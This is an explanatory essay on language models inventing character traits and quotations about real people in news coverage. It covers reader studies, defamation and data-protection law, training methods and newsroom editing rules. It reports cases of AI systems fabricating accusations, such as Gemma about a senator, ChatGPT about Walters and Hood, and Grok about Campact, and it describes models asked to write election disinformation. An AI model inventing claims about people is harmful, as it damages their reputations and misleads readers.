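In June 2024 a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written some of them. One rating was for authenticity, meaning how likely it was that the person had really said this. The researchers compared the AI answers with the real ones using

r = (A − B) / (A + B)

The calculation ranks the pairs of answers by the gap between their ratings, with the widest gap ranked highest. A is the sum of the ranks for pairs where the AI answer did better, and B is the sum for pairs where the real answer did better. If the two kinds of answer did equally well, r is zero.

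| What participants saw | r for authenticity | AI answers' share of the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.55 | 78% |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 64% |
| One answer, the name and a short biography | 0.25 | 63% |

Participants rated the AI answers as more authentic than the real ones in all three settings, though the gap was much smaller when they had something to compare the answers with. They did not believe everything they were shown, since they rated real answers as clearly less authentic when the researchers attributed them to a randomly chosen person. The AI answers evidently fitted what participants already thought of the speaker.

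That result is worrying because an invented quotation can pass as real by sounding typical. It may help explain how "turncoats" got into print. However, the guests were improvising on television, while the model produced tidy prose. Herbold told 404 Media that the comparison was "a bit unfair" on coherence, which participants also rated. Among people who knew a speaker well, the difference in authenticity was no longer statistically significant, although that group was smaller and its ratings followed much the same pattern.

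An authentic-sounding answer does little harm if the person would have said much the same thing. Participants judged 255 of the 520 pairs to differ in content. The researchers read 50 of those and found 13 in which the AI answer took a different position from the real one. Applied to all the pairs, that gives

(13 / 50) × (255 / 520) ≈ 13%

With only 50 pairs read, sampling error alone makes any value from about 7% to 19% plausible. The estimate also assumes that none of the other 265 pairs contained a difference of position.

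Herbold and colleagues tested first-person statements, not descriptions of traits. It seems likely, though this is an inference, that readers would accept an invented trait at least as easily. "Venn is combative" is not in Ada Venn's own voice, so readers can't compare it with the way she speaks.

### What stays with a reader

Most research on how false descriptions affect people's opinions predates language models and used human-written sentences. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues showed people headlines about someone they otherwise knew nothing about. A question about whether the person had done something wrong left nearly as bad an impression as a direct accusation. Even a denial left a worse impression than a neutral headline.

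A GPT-2 model described one politician as under house arrest, when the closest sentence the outlet had published was a question. If a question alone can lower readers' opinion of someone, the newspaper may already have done part of the damage. The model's statement would add to that damage by removing the doubt, but perhaps by less than the change in meaning suggests.

Corrections change people's beliefs more than their feelings. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson gave people negative information about a political candidate and then corrected it. They accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the information, even when the correction came immediately. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, where fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made people's beliefs more accurate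 without changing how much they liked him.

An invented trait may be even harder to correct than a false accusation. The Times could replace Poilievre's false quotation with a real one. A newspaper that has called Venn arrogant without grounds can withdraw the word, but it can't easily publish a fact that disproves it.

It is much less certain whether false descriptions change votes. Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed people photographs of pairs of candidates they didn't recognise. The candidate they judged more competent had won about 70% of the US Senate races. These snap judgments correlated with election results, but the study doesn't show that they caused them, since stronger candidates might also have better photographs. Bartels (2002), in *The Impact of Candidate Traits in American Presidential Elections*,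 estimated that voters' views of the candidates' characters had only modest net effects on six presidential elections, though a modest effect could still decide a race as close as that of 2000.

The argument that an invented trait could lose a politician votes combines studies of different things. One shows that people accept AI-written statements as genuine, others show that impressions outlast corrections, and others connect impressions with votes. One experiment could test most of the argument by showing one group of readers a trait invented by a model and another group a supported one, correcting the first group, and then asking both groups what they think of the politician.

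### When somebody invents the trait on purpose

A language model can also write a false description because someone asks for one. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports experiments in which people judged whether a human or one of 13 models had written false claims that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds. The accusation came from the researchers' instructions, so the rate at which models invent traits by themselves is a poor measure of this risk.

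*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent collection of British examples. It covers 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had, or may have, made or altered. Politics came up in 71 of them. The most common political format was video, with or without sound, that showed well-known politicians or other establishment figures announcing policies that did not exist.

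The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 items had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, fraud or abuse. The other 66 had little or no such potential, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim. The researchers rated potential harm and did not measure actual harm, and fact-checkers choose what to check partly by how harmful it looks. Full Fact was certain in only 33 cases that AI had been involved.

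A fake video of a politician announcing a policy attributes words to that person that they never said, as the Poilievre quotation did. But the video is meant to deceive, while the Times's error was unintentional, so measures against deliberate fakes, such as finding and banning the accounts behind them, would not have prevented it.

### Reporters get people wrong too

Journalists misdescribed people long before language models existed. Cyca, who strongly opposes AI in journalism, gives an example from the Times. In 2019 a Times reporter wrote about poverty in Cape Dorset, a community in the Canadian Arctic. The artist Ooloosie Saila, who had thought the article was about her work, later objected, "I'm not poor."

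Errors are common in ordinary journalism. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Maier surveyed people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources, and they reported errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. The EBU's journalists found a significant inaccuracy in a fifth of AI answers, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Maier's sources also counted minor errors and were checking stories they knew at first hand. The EBU did not test human reporters on the same questions, so its figures can't show that machines do worse.

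Public figures can also dispute false claims publicly. In autumn 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its model Gemma had made up a serious accusation against her, and Google then removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. A party leader such as Poilievre can correct a misquotation on television.

People can only dispute a description they know about. A newspaper prints the same sentence for everyone, so the person it describes will usually hear of it, but a chatbot's answer about a politician may have only one reader. Apple's summaries depended on which alerts were waiting on each phone, so the BBC thought most of them were probably unique. Apple did not disclose how many errors users had reported.

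False descriptions harm local politicians more than senators. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been the whistleblower in a bribery scandal. In 2023, members of the public told him that ChatGPT's answers listed him as one of the offenders. He threatened to sue OpenAI and later dropped the case.

A model that tends to call a politician immature may do so for thousands of users, whereas a reporter's prejudice affects only that reporter's articles. But a company can also correct the model's fault for all its users at once, as Apple did by switching its summaries off, which no publisher can do with the habits of its staff.

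It also matters whether anyone can explain where a description came from. A reporter who calls Venn arrogant may be able to name the meeting or witness the word is based on. A news-tuned model has no record of what its description is based on. Iris was right to ask her question about the Poilievre speech, and the reporter could have answered it before publication by watching the video.

Cyca argues that newspapers should treat an AI fabrication as seriously as a human one. She notes that freelancers lost work over their use of AI, while the response to the bureau chief's error, in her view, minimised it. The comparison with Jayson Blair, a Times reporter who left in 2003 after inventing details for his stories, holds for readers, who end up believing something false either way. But Blair knew that his details were invented, whereas the bureau chief apparently trusted a tool she should have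 checked, and courts put great weight on that difference.

### When the law treats a trait as a fact

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, much depends on whether the statement is one of fact. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to protect a statement merely because its writer calls it an opinion. Someone who writes "in my opinion Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts about Jones, and those facts may be false. But on a matter of public concern, a person suing the press must identify a claim that evidence could prove false.

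By that test, "under house arrest" is clearly a statement of fact, and "immature" almost never is. "Bully" could be either, depending on the context. In a report of an election quarrel, most readers would take it as an insult. In an article about why city staff keep resigning, it could mean that Venn mistreated them, which witnesses could confirm or deny. The law therefore gives little protection against much of what a news-tuned model writes about character, even when the model invented it.

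Someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. A publisher can therefore be liable for writing "Venn is described as corrupt" even if the articles do describe her that way.

The leading case on false quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The Supreme Court recognised that made-up words can hurt a speaker by suggesting a bad trait or an attitude the speaker doesn't have, whether or not the words contain any false fact. It also held that changing someone's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning. Turning Poilievre's proposal for petitions into a demand for immediate resignations might well qualify as material, but it would be harder to show that sounding fierce damages an opposition leader's reputation.

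English law is stricter on publishers in some respects. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, but the publisher must then prove that a statement of fact is true. A publisher can also defend a statement as honest opinion if the statement indicates the basis for the opinion and an honest person could have held it on facts that existed at the time.

A bare sentence such as "Venn is arrogant" gives no basis for the opinion, so it might not meet the first of those conditions. The defence also fails if the claimant shows that the publisher did not hold the opinion. Parliament wrote that rule with human authors in mind, and it fits badly when a program wrote the sentence. An editor who read the sentence and agreed with it would have a stronger defence than one who published it unread.

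### What a public figure has to prove

American law makes it hard for politicians to win a defamation suit, even over a false statement of fact. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court extended the rule to other public figures in 1967. A year later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, it explained that a reckless publisher must actually have had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to check is not enough by itself.

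A politician suing in the United States over a quotation like Poilievre's would therefore probably lose if the reporter honestly took it for a transcript. In Canada, however, since *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), a publisher can defend a false statement on a matter of public interest by showing that it tried diligently to verify it. A reporter who had a link to the video and didn't play it would have difficulty showing that.

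The best-known ruling on a chatbot's output is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. In fact, the suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the answer was wrong and never published it.

On 19 May 2025 a state court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several separate reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the other signs that it was unreliable. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or had acted with actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. Finally, it found that he had no damages to recover, because the only person who read the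 answer had not believed it.

The ruling does not give chatbot companies general protection. It came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually good for OpenAI. A private person can recover for real losses without proving actual malice, for example after being turned down for a job by an employer who believed a chatbot's false answer. The ruling also doesn't help a newspaper that prints a chatbot's invention, because the newspaper is making the statement itself, to readers who see no warning.

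People have also sued over other companies' systems. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false claims its chatbot made about his conduct. They settled that August, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. He sued Google in October. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The claim had appeared on Grok's own social media account, and the court treated it as xAI's statement.

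All these disputes concern acts, accusations or money, which evidence can settle. We would expect this if describing someone with a trait such as "arrogant" seldom gives them grounds to sue.

American companies have another possible defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The law suits a chatbot less well than a forum that hosts a user's insult, because the company's own system writes the chatbot's statements. The *Walters* ruling was not based on Section 230.

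### Accuracy and labels in European law

EU data protection law can apply even when a false description doesn't damage a person's reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to keep the data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can also demand that inaccurate data about them be corrected.

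Data protection law covers traits as well as dates and addresses. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments count as personal data if they relate to a particular person. It is much less clear what would make "arrogant" accurate. A company could perhaps show that someone had described Venn that way, but it would have no such evidence for a trait the model invented.

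Correcting a model is also harder than correcting a database. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date alone. A month later a taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about possible errors does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. A disclaimer that helped OpenAI in Georgia may therefore protect it much less in Europe.

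Data protection law restricts newspapers less than chatbot companies. The GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect freedom of expression, and the exemptions differ from country to country. Without them, a politician could use correction requests to dispute every unflattering description.

The EU's AI Act added a duty of disclosure and set it to apply from 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose this. A website that automatically published descriptions of election candidates would normally have to label them.

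Text is exempt from the labelling duty if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most newspapers could meet those conditions. The exemption applies even if the review missed errors, so an invented trait that an editor overlooked could appear without a label. The duty came too late for the Poilievre article, but the exemption would probably have covered it anyway.

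The duty may well not cover a summary like Apple's, which a phone composes for one user, because it is hard to say that anyone has published it. Even where a label is required, readers learn from it only that AI wrote the text, not which traits came from the reporting and which the model made up.

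## How to check a description before it is published

An editor who has the article a description is based on can check each trait against a passage in it. This takes time, and it may be impossible if the model wrote the description without a source article, so the safeguards have to begin with the training text.

### Cleaning the training text

Developers of news-tuned models should keep the speaker in every training sentence, as in "Ada Venn's election rival called her a bully". If the speaker comes first, a limit on output length can't cut the name off. This takes little effort, but the experiments by Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model might leave out the rival anyway.

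*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every training document an identifier and trains the model to supply the identifier with its answer. An editor could use the identifier to look up the article, but would still have to read it, because the model generates the identifier like any other text and can get it wrong.

Builders should also remove training descriptions that the article doesn't support, especially if a machine wrote them. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news articles and chat dialogues, then had GPT-4o mark the words the source did not support. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 64% of one small model's summaries contained unsupported words, compared with 17% for a model about eight times as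 large.

They then trained some models on only the clean summaries and others on both the clean and the faulty ones, using the marked words as examples of what to avoid. In the most stable version, each marked word adds −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so the model learns to make it less likely. Training on both worked slightly better than training on clean summaries alone. On the dialogues, an automatic faithfulness score, where 1 is best, rose from 0.868 to 0.896 for the small model and from 0.900 to 0.918 for the large one. The lower score in each pair comes from a model already trained on only clean summaries, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing the faulty ones.

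GPT-4o is also an imperfect cleaner, given its tendency to accept details that are true but absent from the source.

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained models to prefer a sound summary to a deliberately falsified one. Faithfulness rose from 0.72 to 0.77 in a model with half a billion parameters, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 in one with 7 billion, where training on the sound summaries alone did just as well.

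The kind of falsehood also affected the score. The smallest model scored 0.73 without any falsified summaries, 0.71 with summaries that contained only false names and similar details, and 0.77 when those summaries also contained a small amount of unsupported material. An invented trait is usually an unsupported addition of this kind, so a builder who tries this method should plant false adjectives as well as false names.

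### Training a model to leave things out

The training text also needs examples in which the right answer is that the newspaper reported nothing. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes a way to make them. One model changes a detail in a real question about a document so that the document no longer answers it. For example, "Who called Venn a bully?" could become "Who called Venn a coward?" A second model then reads more of the document to confirm that the answer is missing. Because the two questions look alike, the model being trained has to use the article to tell them apart.

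In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included unanswerable questions in their training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On short questions, a right answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing therefore scored higher on average than refusing whenever the model was more than 10% likely to be right. A newspaper would want a much stricter rule for statements about people, such as the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose.

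In two tests made up of unanswerable questions, even the lenient rule raised the share that one model correctly declined, from 53.9% to 93.4% in the first and from 5.5% to 78.1% in the second.

For longer answers, Wang and colleagues gave the main reward only if the reference material supported every claim. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) also used an all-or-nothing reward. A model earned it if a checking program found no contradiction between its answer and a set of web documents.

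Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that rewarding a model for the share of its sentences that sources support can backfire. Their model learned to copy from its sources, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. They then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something to the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%.

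| Study | Task | Unsupported before | Unsupported after | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Biographies from memory | 76.2% | 45.8% | 30.0, then 13.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Biographies from memory | 71.3% | 47.8% | 16.6, then 5.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions about a supplied document | 16.4% | 7.4% | 8.5, then 4.5 |
| Pham and colleagues | Questions with supplied passages | 33.2% | 24.8% | – |

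The last row gives the share of sentences that human checkers found unsupported. The other rows give shares of claims, as judged by language models. All the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The main drawback is shorter answers, but they don't always lose much of value. In biographies written by Chen and colleagues' model, the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong. Wang and colleagues' model lost more when it had a document. Its unsupported claims fell from about 1.4 per answer to 0.3, but its supported ones fell from about 7.1 to 4.2, so it lost nearly three supported claims for every unsupported one it avoided.

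A reward that only checks for contradictions is also poorly suited to traits, because few web pages contradict the claim that someone is generous. A model could keep inventing such traits and still receive the full reward. A reward that requires support would penalise them. Fine-tuning a model on the most accurate of its own answers is simpler than either, but it barely helped when Chen and colleagues tried it, and 75.3% of claims in the biographies were still unsupported.

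Checking so many answers is slow. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), VeriScore can take several minutes to check one answer. At three minutes each, one machine would need 500 hours to check 10,000 answers. Chen and colleagues made training two to four times faster by checking each answer as a whole instead of claim by claim.

The table suggests that supplying a document helps more than this training. With a document, Wang and colleagues' untrained model made unsupported claims 16.4% of the time. Without one, the trained model still did so 47.8% of the time, or 24.3% when the training also scored a summary of the model's reasoning. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

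### Giving the model the article

A model that has the article can still misreport it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and asked five questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 30% contained something the documents did not support. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, and 40% for each of the other two. One person judged all the answers, and there were so few answers that the gap between the tools could be due to chance.

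For checking, the kinds of error matter more than the rates. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. They more often added descriptions of the sources, such as who an article was written for, or stated one person's opinion as fact, as with a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without naming who held that view, the same fault as "is described as" in the GPT-2 prompts.

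Hagar and colleagues recommend using tools that cite their sources or, failing that, requiring the model to mark a passage for every claim. For a description of a person, the prompt should ask for each trait, the exact words that support it, the speaker and the date, and allow the answer "not reported". A text search can then catch made-up quotations by checking whether the quoted words appear in the article, but an editor has to judge whether a real passage supports the trait.

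In *NewsLensAI*, a short paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh tested a method that needs no training. A program finds the people, organisations, places and dates in an article, and the prompt lists them as important. On 1,500 news articles, adding the list cut the number of invented names and similar items in the summaries by about 60%.

The list does much less to correct how a summary portrays people. A summary can call Venn "reckless" while using only names from the list. With the list, 26.7% of Llama 3's summaries still had a different political slant from the article, down from 41.3%, and the tone differed in about a third. Maheshwari and colleagues relied on automatic measures and plan to add human evaluation. They did not try listing the article's descriptions of people alongside the names, which would address invented traits more directly.

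### Editing a paragraph, trait by trait

Suppose a newspaper has published this article about an imaginary transport minister:

"Transport minister Ilse Marrow cancelled the northern rail contract on Tuesday, two days after auditors reported that its cost had doubled. She left without taking questions. Opposition spokesman Dan Petrie called the decision 'panicky'. A rail union official said Marrow 'may be ready to compromise' on pay. Marrow told parliament, 'I will not sign a cheque I cannot explain.'"

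A model with this article in its prompt writes:

"The panicky but decisive Ilse Marrow cancelled the northern rail contract on Tuesday. Known for her secrecy, the popular former engineer is ready to compromise with the unions. 'I will never sign a cheque I cannot explain,' she said."

The editor lists every trait and quotation before changing anything, then looks for the passage behind each.

| In the draft | In the article | Change | Reason |
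|---|---|---|---|
| "panicky" | Petrie's word for the decision | Restore Petrie and "the decision" | The draft turns a rival's criticism of one decision into her character |
| "decisive" | She acted two days after the auditors reported | Give the act and its timing | Readers can judge whether that was decisive or hasty |
| "Known for her secrecy" | She left without taking questions | Give the act | One occasion doesn't show a habit, and nobody in the article calls her secretive |
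| "popular" | Nothing | Delete | It has no passage |
| "former engineer" | Nothing | Delete, unless a reliable source confirms it | It may be true, but the model didn't get it from the article |
| "ready to compromise with the unions" | A union official said she "may be", on pay | Restore the official, "may" and "on pay" | The draft turns one person's guess into a fact and broadens it |
| "I will never sign" | "I will not sign", in parliament | Restore the exact words and the setting | Readers take quotation marks to mean exact words |

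The edited paragraph reads:

"Ilse Marrow cancelled the northern rail contract on Tuesday, two days after auditors reported that its cost had doubled, and left without taking questions. Opposition spokesman Dan Petrie called the decision 'panicky'. A rail union official said Marrow 'may be ready to compromise' on pay. 'I will not sign a cheque I cannot explain,' she told parliament."

The edit lengthened the description from 39 words to 57, and it is now almost the same as the article. The edit also restored the mention of the auditors' report, without which the cancellation looks arbitrary. If the source had been a dozen long articles, the model's choice of material would still have saved some work.

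Two scoring rules from recent research help with doubtful cases. *Averaging Bias* (2026) passes a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it, and a checker who is in doubt rejects it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) also requires a summary to keep the strength of the original claim, so dropping "may" is a fault. It counts a summary that quietly corrects a false claim as unfaithful too, so an editor who thinks the article is wrong should check with its reporter before changing the summary.

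A program shouldn't make these decisions. In *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a small checker that had a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Correcting what has already appeared

If an invented trait gets through, the newspaper should name the error on the article's page and state that no source supported it. Removing the article without explanation does not correct what readers already believe. In Tobitt's round-up, the Australian site Crikey explained why it had retracted an article written with AI help, whereas the Guardian gave only "editorial reasons" for a removal.

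The correction also has to reach other copies of the story, so an editor should check the printed edition, newsletters, social media posts, phone alerts and any outlets that republished it. The newspaper's own archive needs correcting too, because a search tool or the next round of fine-tuning may draw on it. If "secretive" stays in the archive, the next editor who looks for a passage to support that description of Marrow will find the uncorrected story.

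### What newsroom rules cover

Most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing, according to Columbia Journalism Review. One of them is Abridged, a local news site run by the California public broadcaster PBS KVIE. Lillis (2026) explains in *A human being wrote this* that its staff don't use generative AI to write articles, newsletters or social media posts. This keeps traits invented by a model out of published descriptions, provided that reporters don't paraphrase a description from an AI summary.

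Other newsrooms allow journalists to use AI but require checks. Coda Story's *Our policies* allows AI text as a rough draft but requires a journalist to write the published prose. It also requires reporters to check quotations from AI transcripts against the original audio. *Core principles*, from the Oregon public broadcaster OPB, requires a human to fact-check AI-generated information before it is published.

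Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) is looser. It makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, but lets chatbots answer readers without prior human review if the tool has safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. A reader who asks such a chatbot what a minister is like could get an answer with an invented trait that no editor has seen.

The technology site Ars Technica has the rule that best fits the problem. According to Feedbagel's *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, staff may not use AI to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, including any "characterization of someone's views". This would have prohibited the Poilievre quotation, but it would not clearly prohibit the site from calling someone "secretive" in its own voice, because the word would not be attributed to a source.

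None of these rules, as quoted here, requires a supporting passage for each trait. Newsroom policies emphasise human verification, but a 2026 research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, found them poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in tools that other companies make. An editor who checks one description at a time may find a passage to support every trait and still miss that the tool tends to choose harsher passages for one party.

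### Time, trust and fair judgement

Checking a description can take longer than writing it. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the business news site Quartz relied mainly on one person who produced more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and check each story. The paragraph about Marrow alone had seven items to check. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure.

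Whether a model saves time depends on how many traits and quotations an editor has to check. Rewriting a local report by hand can take the BBC about 30 minutes. If a model did it in one minute and the draft contained 15 traits and quotations, the newsroom would save time only if checking each one took less than about two minutes. That is more realistic if the model supplies the passages it relied on. If the editor still can't keep up, the newsroom should publish fewer stories or have a reporter write the descriptions.

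Reviewers may also trust text because it reads well. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts that his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet he later found 26 quotations that did not hold up. Another such round might not have helped, since editors can improve a sentence many times without opening its source. Working from a list of traits and quotations makes it harder to skip checking the source. For a sensitive story, a second person could search the article without seeing which passages the model had offered.

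The rule against unsupported traits should apply only to what a model adds, because a profile needs a reporter's judgement. A reporter who has followed Marrow for years may have good reason to call her guarded, and a profile that only listed her acts would tell readers less. The reporter should be free to use the word, with some of the evidence beside it, because the reporter can explain and defend it.

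Replacing traits with acts doesn't guarantee fairness either. "Left without taking questions" is accurate, but it makes Marrow look evasive, and she may have answered questions for an hour the day before. The editor should find out whether the act was typical before using it to describe her.
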